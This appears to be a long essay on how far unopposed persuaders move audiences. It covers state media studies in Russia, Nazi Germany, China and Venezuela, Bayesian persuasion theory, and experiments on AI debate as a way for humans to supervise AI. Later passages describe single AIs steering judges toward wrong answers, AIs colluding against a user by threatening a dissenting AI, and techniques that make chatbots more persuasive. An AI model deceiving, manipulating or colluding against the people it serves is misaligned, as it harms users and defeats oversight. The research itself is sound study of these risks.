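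A correction can also leave people without an explanation of what happened. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson. This suggests that a critic needs to offer another explanation as well as a denial.

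Answers that mainly attack the persuader's credibility may wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources. They credited an article on atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readers who trusted the source had moved towards the article's position, compared with 7% of those who did not. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, partly because readers who distrusted the source had become more favourable to the article's position.

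A message can regain some of its influence after its source has been discredited, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. One explanation is that people remember an argument for longer than they connect it with its source. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) pooled later experiments on the effect. It does not always occur, but it was stronger when people learned that the source was unreliable only after they had heard the message, as they would from a late answer. Some of the persuasion may therefore return if a critic exposes a dishonest persuader only once and does not refute the arguments.

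An answer is also of limited use to people who have already acted. A voter who learns the day after an election that an advertisement was false cannot take back the vote. Someone who began smoking because of a commercial may believe every health warning and still be unable to stop.

How long a one-sided gain lasts therefore depends on what the persuader wants. If people can revise their opinion at any time, a strong answer can undo the gain whenever it reaches them, especially if they have never heard an objection before. But a persuader that needs only a vote, a signature or a sale has to keep a good answer from people only until they act.

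## Persuasion where one sender controls the broadcasts or rivals stay silent

A government that controls the broadcasters can keep good rebuttals of its claims from its audience for years. Radio and television signals reach some places and miss others, so researchers have compared people who heard only one side's broadcasts with similar people who also heard another side's.

These studies often found effects of several percentage points of the vote, much larger than those of American advertising. But official broadcasts could backfire among audiences who already disagreed with them, and many people avoided them when they had something else to watch. When rivals were free to speak but stayed silent, the persuader gained less than we might expect, because voters still knew which party was speaking.

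### Russia's one independent channel

Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 came close to a test of the effect of one opposing channel. The government-controlled national channels supported Unity, a party that Kremlin allies had founded less than three months earlier. NTV, a private channel and the only national one independent of the government, favoured some of Unity's opponents. About a quarter of the population could not receive it.

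Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without NTV. The channel largely used transmitters that the Soviet authorities had built for educational television, so its reach had little to do with the politics of the 1990s. After adjusting for measurable differences between the areas, they treated the remaining variation in NTV's reach as accidental. They found no similar pattern in the 1995 election, which took place before NTV's network had expanded.

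Access to NTV lowered Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of the voters Unity lost may have stayed home. In a survey, NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

Unity won about 23% of the national vote, one point less than the Communists. If NTV lowered Unity's vote by 8.9 points among the three-quarters of voters who could watch it, taking the channel off the air would have added about 6.7 points to Unity's national share and put it clearly in first place. By comparison, American presidential candidates gain only a fraction of a point from a large advantage in advertising.

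However, the audience was unusually easy to persuade. Hardly anyone had heard of Unity before the autumn, and NTV offered hours of news every day rather than thirty-second advertisements. The comparison also measures only how much support NTV took from Unity, the government's party. It doesn't measure how much the government's own channels achieved, because they broadcast almost everywhere and there was no group of voters without them to compare.

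### German radio before and after January 1933

German radio stations broadcast first against the Nazis and then for them. Until 1929 they carried mostly non-political programmes such as music and lectures. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then introduced political news that favoured it and gave no airtime to the Nazis or the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations, which broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the March election.

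Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. They calculated signal strength from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain, and also used local radio subscription figures. They followed the same places from one election to the next, so lasting differences between places, such as those between cities and villages, cannot explain the results.

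| Election | Political content of the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the government, no Nazi airtime | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The reversal is good evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If places with good reception had been less friendly to the Nazis for some other reason, they should not have moved towards the party faster than other places in 1933.

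The 1933 estimate is the less certain of the two. By then the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders, suppressing left-wing newspapers and attacking Social Democratic meetings. If they did more of this in places with good reception, some of the 2.9 points came from fear. The broadcasts ran for only five weeks and were aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Even so, the estimate implies that radio accounted for about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the previous November.

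The 1930 result shows how little a monopoly of one channel may achieve. The Nazis had no access to radio, yet their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.2%. Radio seems to have reduced their share by about 4 points while support for the governing parties collapsed. The Nazis reached voters through rallies, posters and newspapers, and voters didn't need radio to learn about the economic depression.

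After 1933 the regime silenced nearly all its opponents. Adena and colleagues measured the influence of radio in these years by how often ordinary Germans wrote antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and denounced Jews to the authorities. These denunciations led to most deportations before 1942. On average, places with better reception had more letters and more denunciations. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had deep roots, which the researchers judged partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350.

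Among places that had a sizable Jewish community and no such history, those with better reception had fewer letters and fewer deportations. So propaganda can backfire even when no one is allowed to answer it. Adena and colleagues suggest that the broadcasts taught these listeners something about the regime and made them less willing to cooperate with it.

Because denunciations fell in some places, at least part of radio's effect must have come from changing what listeners thought. If the broadcasts had only shown antisemites that nobody would punish them, denunciations would have risen in some places and stayed the same in others.

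A monopoly that lasts for years may also leave opinions that outlive it. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than those born earlier or later, especially in districts that had been antisemitic before 1933. The regime had controlled schools and youth groups as well as the radio, a far more complete monopoly than any broadcaster has, and it had started with children, who had few opinions to defend.

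### Hitler's speeches in contested elections

Nazi propaganda was one reason Lazarsfeld began his study of Erie County in 1940. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, write that Lazarsfeld had observed Hitler's apparent influence and wanted to know whether a campaign could manipulate the public at will. Most researchers after him studied American presidential races, in which the two sides are usually well matched. Selb and Munzert instead studied Hitler's campaigns, which far exceeded those of his rivals.

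Bavaria and many other German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, after poor Nazi results in several state elections persuaded officials that he was no longer a danger. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, including people who came more than once.

Simply comparing visited and unvisited counties would mislead, because Hitler chose where to speak. He went mainly to populous places and, from 1932, to places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from such factors, earlier Nazi results, and the schedule of Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had a similar chance, and compared how the vote had changed in each. They left out counties next to a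 visited one because their residents might have travelled to hear him.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of all eligible voters. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi vote grew most, it grew slightly less in the counties he visited. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no clear difference. The largest effect was in 1930, when his visits lowered turnout by an estimated 2.4 points compared with similar places he had not visited. Most of the lost votes seem to have been Communist, perhaps because Nazi violence kept the party's supporters at home.

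Opponents' campaigning could have hidden some of the effect here. Unlike a canvasser's visit, a Hitler rally was public, and local records describe both sides putting up more posters and handing out more leaflets before he arrived. Selb and Munzert had no national data on these reactions, so their results show a visit's effect after the other parties had responded. That effect could be close to zero even if the speech itself was persuasive.

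Hitler's visits clearly helped him in only one election, the presidential runoff of April 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the incumbent, had led the first round by 49.5% to 30.1%. He did not campaign himself, and he issued a decree limiting the runoff campaign to six days. Hitler hired an aeroplane and spoke at 21 places, up to five in a day. His vote rose by more than two million between the rounds, and some of that gain seems to have come from the speeches. He still lost by 53% to 36.7%.

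Every speech before the runoff also came within six days of the vote, so its effect had little time to fade. That timing, rather than the missing opponent, may explain some or all of the effect. When Selb and Munzert counted only the appearances in the last weeks before each of the other elections, the results were inconclusive. The runoff was also one-sided only on the ground, because Hindenburg had the advantage on the radio, and Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts raised his vote.

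Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only after the party had begun to control the state and the media. The radio results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the two studies measured different things. The speech study estimated the effect of adding one speech to everything else the Nazis did in a county. The radio study compared people who could hear five weeks of daily broadcasts with people who could not. Radio might have done more than speeches even if the other parties had kept their share of the airtime.

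### Audiences that do not look for the other side

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around the block with software, usually for a small fee. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them, chosen at random, free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months.

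Access alone changed almost nothing. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent hardly any time on foreign news. Another group received the same access, and for four months the researchers also offered these students small payments for answering quiz questions whose answers were in foreign news reports. The students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that Chinese media did not report, trusted their government less and became more pessimistic about the economy.

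The censored students had little idea that foreign news was worth reading. They had apparently not been avoiding it out of firm loyalty, since they changed their minds once they read it. A government in this position can leave rival messages available to anyone who makes a modest effort, because most people will not make that effort.

The information also didn't spread far, as roommates of the students who read foreign news learned only a little of it from them. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens had free access. The students attended selective universities and were probably more curious about foreign news than most people, so demand in the wider population could be even lower. Much of the evidence on attitudes is self-reported, and the students may have learned from a few months of reading which answers interested the researchers.

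East Germany offers an older example of rival broadcasts that did little harm to a regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden and in the far north-east could not. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used surveys from the late 1980s and found that access to Western television had made people more satisfied with life under communism. Many watched it for entertainment, which made life in East Germany easier.

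People do look for other sources when a government takes away something they already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of users to get software to evade it. They wanted their photographs back, but they also found political news, as many went on to join Twitter and Facebook and read Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked long before.

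### Audiences that switch channels

A government that forces broadcasters to carry its message cannot easily make people watch it. Under Hugo Chávez, the Venezuelan government often interrupted every broadcast channel at once, without notice, to show official speeches and ceremonies known as *cadenas*. Cable channels did not have to carry them.

Brian Knight and Ana Tribin (2019), in *The Limits of Propaganda*, used detailed television ratings to track what viewers did when a *cadena* began. Many stopped watching, and the drop was larger among viewers of private channels than among viewers of state television. Households with cable could switch to something else. The people the government most needed to persuade were therefore the most likely to miss the message.

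Ratings don't measure whether the viewers who stayed were persuaded, or even in the room. But the study shows that a broadcaster without political rivals can still have to compete with soap operas and baseball. People without cable had fewer other programs to choose from, which may be why compulsory broadcasts were more powerful in the 1930s, when a listener's main alternative was to turn off the radio.

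In May 2007 Chávez's government also closed a rival by refusing to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular opposition channel. A pro-government channel took over the frequency overnight. Knight and Tribin examined the closure in another study, *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*. The replacement had fewer viewers than RCTV, while the audience of Globovisión, the only remaining opposition channel, grew. Support for Chávez then fell in places that could receive Globovisión compared with places that could not.

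Removing one of two critical channels therefore seems to have hurt the government where people could still watch the other. RCTV's viewers may have heard harsher criticism on Globovisión, or they may have resented losing a favourite channel and heard their resentment confirmed there. Either way, a persuader that silences most of its opposition cannot count on most of the benefit of silencing all of it.

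### Rivals who keep quiet

In a free country, a persuader may face no opposition because the people who could object choose not to. Zaller's model predicts that attentive voters of both parties will move together when their leaders agree and split by party when their leaders disagree. It predicts that inattentive voters will move little in either case.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that attentive people receive 90% of the arguments about a war and inattentive people receive 10%. Both groups accept half of the arguments they receive from their own party's leaders and a tenth of those they receive only from the other party's leaders. The table shows the percentage of people persuaded to support the war minus the percentage persuaded to oppose it.

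| Position of party leaders | Voters | Inattentive | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties for the war | Republicans | +5 | +45 |
| Both parties for the war | Democrats | +5 | +45 |
| Republicans for, Democrats against | Republicans | +4 | +36 |
| Republicans for, Democrats against | Democrats | −4 | −36 |

If the parties are the same size and their leaders disagree, each side persuades many of its attentive voters, but average support does not change because the two groups move in opposite directions and their shifts cancel. When leaders agree, both groups move in the same direction, so their shifts do not cancel.

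Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, leading politicians in both parties at first supported sending troops, and people who followed politics closely were more supportive than others, whichever party they preferred. In November President George H. W. Bush announced a much larger deployment that would allow an attack. Prominent Democrats objected that economic sanctions needed more time, and the views of attentive Democrats began to diverge from those of attentive Republicans. In January 1991 Senate Democrats voted 45 to 10 against authorizing the war. Once the fighting started, most critics of the war stopped objecting, and support rose in both parties.

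However, these politicians' opinions were not randomly assigned. One country's invasion of another may have persuaded leaders and attentive voters separately, and the plan to attack may have divided both groups for the same reasons. Politicians also watch the polls and may keep quiet because the public already agrees with the persuader, which is Klapper's point about unopposed messages.

The debate before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a harder case for Zaller. Democrats in Congress were divided over authorizing the war in October 2002, voting 29 to 21 in favour in the Senate and 126 to 81 against in the House. Most of the party's best-known leaders supported the authorization, and few spoke strongly against the war in the months that followed. If the absence of a reply were enough to persuade people, attentive Democrats should have moved towards President George W. Bush's position.

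Adam Berinsky (2007), in *Assuming the Costs of War*, showed that the best-informed Democrats and Republicans were the furthest apart on the war. In Berinsky's view, people don't need to hear an opposing argument if they know who wants the policy. A Democrat who distrusted Bush could treat his support for the war as a reason to oppose it.

Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino (2011) suggest another reason in *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion*. They examined the evening news on the three main American networks before the invasion. Democratic politicians rarely appeared as critics of the war, but foreign leaders and United Nations officials often did. Hayes and Guardino found that these foreign critics increased opposition among Democrats and independents who followed the news. If they are right, Zaller's model still holds, because attentive Democrats did hear a case against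 the war.

These explanations have different implications for a persuader whose rivals are silent. If Berinsky is right, the persuader won't convince anyone who has a reason to distrust it, even if everyone else is silent. If Hayes and Guardino are right, it may convince those people too, but only if foreign and other outside critics are also silent. Both explanations could be true, and it's hard to separate them using the American surveys because the people who knew most about Bush's position also saw the most news.

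Berinsky's account also implies that a persuader with no party would meet less of this resistance. When leaders of both parties back a policy, neither Democrats nor Republicans can reject it simply because it comes from the other party.

### Control over what people know

The simple formula for opposed campaigns treats baseline support as fixed, but it depends on what people know about prices, wars and the conduct of officials, and they learn much of that from the news. Someone who controls the news can therefore change the baseline as well as the arguments. A persuader whose rivals merely stay silent doesn't have this power, because reporters, foreign broadcasters and ordinary critics can still reveal facts.

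Secrecy can give even an elected government part of this advantage. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American critics could speak freely, but the evidence about Iraq's weapons was classified. In October 2002 the government published a version of its intelligence assessment. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that this version left out many of the doubts in the secret one. Senators who had read the secret version could not quote it in public, so opponents could question the government's judgement but could not show voters how uncertain its own analysts were.

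More facts would not necessarily have changed many minds. In a 2004 survey, Berinsky asked people how many American soldiers had died in Iraq and then told some of them the correct number. Learning the number made no difference to their support for the war. People who can follow a party's position may not need the facts. Chen and Yang's students, who had seen little criticism of their government, changed their opinions much more, although they also read far more than a single number.

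Even a government that controls television cannot hide what people can see for themselves. In *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News*, Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal (2019) studied more than a decade of news on Russia's largest state-controlled channel. The channel reported bad economic news, which viewers would have noticed anyway in their wages and shopping bills, but blamed it on foreign events. It credited good news to Russian officials. Viewers could not easily check these explanations against their own experience.

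A monopoly can also conceal what other people think. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts before the censors could remove them. The censors left up much harsh criticism of officials and mostly deleted posts that might bring people together for a protest or other joint action, including posts that supported the government. Someone who dislikes a policy but believes everyone else accepts it has good reason to keep quiet, and that silence then misleads the next person. The government doesn't have to persuade either of them that the policy is good.

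Persuasion is hard to measure when one sender controls the broadcasts. People may repeat the official view because they believe it, because they have heard nothing else, or because they are afraid, and all three look like agreement in elections and surveys. The Russian and early German studies avoid much of this problem because voters had a secret ballot and several parties to choose from, but those conditions also mean that neither study covers a case of complete control.

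Control of information can also work without persuasion. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet television first mentioned an accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation, and it gave few details. On 1 May crowds attended the usual parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres away. Officials did not need to argue that the air was safe, because people without a radiation meter had no way of knowing that it might not be. Whoever runs a search engine or an AI system that people rely on for most of their information could leave things out in the same way.

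## What a second advocate adds to a listener's judgement

A rival can push opinion back the other way, but it also has a reason to reveal facts that the first persuader left out, which can help listeners reach the right answer. In economic theory, two well-matched opponents who can prove what they say will reveal everything that matters. Experiments in which people hear two AI systems argue have found a smaller and less reliable benefit.

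### A prosecutor working alone

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result honestly.

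With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. An investigation that always found the truth would produce convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one, which incriminates all the guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them.
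- 70 are innocent, and the investigation incriminates 70 × 3/7 = 30 of them and clears the other 40.

An incriminated defendant has a 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No other investigation could produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 people are. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33. A lone persuader's power over a rational audience therefore depends on how much doubt the audience will tolerate.

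The judge decides 70 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone without evidence would also have been right 70 times, so the investigation helps only the prosecutor. The judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty also stays at 30%, because the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40. A poll that measured only average belief would show no persuasion, although convictions rose from 0 to 60.

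### Adding a defence attorney

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants acquittals. If only the defence could investigate, it would choose not to, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both sides can investigate, the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth in every case and convicts the 30 guilty defendants.

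This happens because each side can add information but cannot remove what the other side has revealed. Suppose the prosecutor has incriminated the same 60 people, half of them guilty. The defence could respond by proving that one of them is guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are then guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor could then prove that one of those 59 is innocent. That leaves 29 guilty people among 58, so the judge convicts all 58. As long as the judge has any doubt, one side can gain by revealing a little more.

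It is a coincidence that the 30 convictions fall halfway between the 60 that the prosecutor gets alone and the 0 that the defence gets alone, as they would if the advocates cancelled each other out. If the judge requires 90% certainty, the prosecutor alone gets 33 convictions, the defence alone gets none, and the two together still produce 30. Adding the second advocate makes the judge's decisions accurate, which cancellation would not do.

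In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied persuaders who already have the evidence and choose what to disclose. They showed that one persuader can be enough to inform a sophisticated listener. A buyer who knows that a seller could prove a car's quality will take silence as a bad sign, so any seller with a decent car has to produce the proof. This works only if the buyer knows what evidence could exist and what the seller wants. An opponent helps most when the listener lacks this knowledge, because each side will produce the evidence that the other is hiding.

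These results require three conditions, any of which can fail: listeners can check the evidence, each advocate can reveal more than the other has revealed, and the advocates' interests are truly opposed.

### When a second advocate does not help

If the attorneys can only make claims, every prosecutor will say that the defendant is guilty and every defence attorney will say the opposite. A rational judge learns nothing from either and acquits everyone. Real listeners may instead believe whoever argues better, even if that person is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reported experiments in which AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false answers when listeners were unsure. Arguing for a false answer was less effective only when the listener was already confident of the true one. Human persuaders also benefited more from arguing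 for the true answer than AI persuaders did.

Advocates who disagree about the verdict may still both withhold information if they share an interest in keeping it secret. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a judge has to decide whether the CIA obtained a defendant's confession to terrorism legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep the CIA's methods hidden from terrorist groups. If they care little about this, they still reveal everything. If they care somewhat more, they may leave the judge only 75% sure of the answer, and if they care a great deal, they reveal nothing.

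The theory also assumes that both sides can run any investigation at no cost. Suppose the defence can afford to recheck only 20 of the 60 incriminated defendants, and the prosecutor's investigation stays the same. On average, the defence clears ten innocent people and the judge still convicts 50 defendants, including 20 who are innocent. The defence prevents a third of the wrongful convictions, but most of the prosecutor's advantage remains.

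A stronger persuader might also bury its opponent's evidence under useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule this out by assuming that the listener can take in everything without effort, and they say their main results need this assumption.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the theory. One group of listeners faced a single persuader, and another faced two competing persuaders who revealed information in turn. The pairs revealed more than the lone persuaders, and their listeners earned more money. But the pairs did not reveal everything, even though the experiment gave them a simple way to do so.

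### Judges who hear one AI or two

AI researchers became interested in opposing advocates because people may soon have to supervise systems that know much more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that experimenters assign it, typically a wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

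*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested judges on questions about long texts that only the advocates could read. In the part of the study with human advocates, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two advocates and 74% after hearing one. Many of the mistakes judges made after hearing one advocate happened because the advocate had obscured the relevant passage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI advocates on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

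Hiding the text from the judges favoured debate, because an advocate could quote a passage that the other side had left out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges who can see all the material themselves do not reliably do better with debate than when they answer alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) moved to a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

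The table shows how often the judges were right. The separate figures for correct and incorrect lone advocates come from combining Rahman and colleagues' detailed results.

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for the correct answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| One AI, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Two AIs arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

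One AI moved judges' accuracy by more than 20 points, up or down depending on which answer it had to defend. When judges started with the right answer and the AI argued against it, about half of them abandoned it. Its average effect was almost zero by design, because the experimenters assigned it roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Judges who heard two AIs debate were much more accurate than those who heard only one AI arguing for the wrong answer, but less accurate than those who heard only one arguing for the right answer. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable AI, a single advocate would have to defend the correct answer about 70% of the time for judges to do as well as they did with debates. On everyday questions, where a good chatbot is right more often than that, adding a second one to argue the opposite could make people less accurate. A second AI would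 be more useful when the first is usually right but misleads people on particular subjects.

The advantage of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views. They were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one AI. Sceptics did better with debate too, at 69% compared with 64%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger advocate, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single advocate was 51% before and 49% after. The people who heard a debate had more room to improve because they started from a lower level, but they also ended up more accurate.

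What people learned may not have carried over to other questions. On a different claim about the same subject, people's accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second advocate might therefore correct one false belief without making people less likely to believe another.

Results are more mixed when an AI is the judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss their answers. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in more varied groups, so adding listeners may help only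 if they don't all think alike.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) studied how good the second advocate has to be. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged the solution. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

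In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and adding the critic made no difference to the score. The judge also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, apparently treating the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With only five combinations, the pattern could have another cause, such as the greater overall ability of the models that benefited. But it fits the theory that an opponent helps by supplying something the listener can check and would otherwise have missed.

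### Several AIs with different goals

Debate puts two AIs on opposite sides of a question. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a looser kind of competition, in which a person consults several AIs whose goals each differ from the person's own in a different way. They prove that the person can sometimes do almost as well as if they had consulted a perfectly aligned AI.

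The main example is a doctor who consults AIs backed by drug companies. Each AI is designed to help the patient, but also to favour its own company's drug. Suppose the doctor has to choose between two companies' drugs. Averaging the two AIs' goals gives each drug the same extra credit from its own company's AI, so the choice depends only on the patient's health, which is the doctor's goal.

The theorem assumes that some weighted average of the AIs' goals matches the user's in this way:

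w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u, with an error of at most ε

Here u is a score from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is for the user, and U₁, U₂ and so on are the same outcome's scores under each AI's goals. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

The theorem guarantees that the user does at most 2ε worse on average than with a perfectly aligned AI. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no AI could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The guarantee assumes that an aligned AI could tell the user the best action, and that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says.

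The proof is short if ε is zero:

1. Suppose the user is doing worse than with a perfectly aligned AI.
2. Any one of the AIs could switch to telling the user the best action. The user would then take that action, whichever AI had revealed it.
3. The switch would raise the user's score, so it would also raise the weighted average of the AIs' scores.
4. An average can rise only if at least one of its parts rises, so at least one AI would gain by making the switch. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium.

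The AIs do not have to value honesty for its own sake, but they do have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with another courtroom example, in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone without evidence. A defence attorney who ignores the prosecutor reveals only enough to get as many people as possible acquitted, which frees all of the innocent and half of the guilty. The judge hears both and is right in two-thirds of cases, the same as without any evidence. Asking several AIs the same question is therefore not enough if each behaves as though it were the only source.

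In small simulations with up to six AIs, going from one AI to two usually improved the user's result considerably. Real systems may behave differently. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that with several persuaders, even one persuader's best response can be too hard to compute in general. Collina and colleagues also assume that developers fix each AI's behaviour before anyone uses it, which is less realistic for systems that keep adapting.

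A bias that all the AIs share would weaken the guarantee. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and each AI's goal gives an extra 0.2 points when the doctor chooses its company's drug. The average of the two goals then adds 0.1 points for prescribing either drug. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the doctor could do up to 0.1 points worse than with an aligned AI. If both drugs would slightly harm a patient, both AIs may have nothing to gain by revealing it. Adding a third drug company would not restore the doctor's full protection, because its AI would also favour prescribing a drug.

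Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might average out if developers all aim for the user's goals and their errors are random and independent. Under their formula, about 1,660 independently trained AIs would be enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.05 when there are ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no number would remove an error they all shared.

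They also gave one language model 100 different prompts and compared the resulting versions with people's average film ratings. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had about 70% less error than the best single version. But the simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single version, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent and random. This comparison did not test how far AIs from different companies share biases.

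Collusion could also defeat the guarantee, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that one AI could make by acting alone. If ε is zero, any agreement that harms the user must leave at least one AI worse off than honest disclosure would, and that AI has a reason to break the agreement. But the other AIs could keep that AI quiet by threatening it or by helping it with another goal.

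## How far AI persuaders move people in conversation

Someone who discusses a political issue with one chatbot hears only one side during the conversation. In British experiments on policy issues, conversations of about ten minutes moved people's views by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and AI was more persuasive than skilled humans using the same chat window. Most of the effect on policy views faded within months. The effects were much smaller in an American presidential race.

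The chatbots had no rival in the session, but the participants had already heard years of news, party politics and other people's opinions. The experiments therefore measure how much one unopposed conversation adds to that exposure, not how far an AI could move people who had never heard another view.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The broadest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues. Most of them then talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for the statement, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Both groups then rated the statement again.

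On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| A second AI that picks the most promising of several possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
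| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The second AI had learned from over 56,000 earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds. It raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

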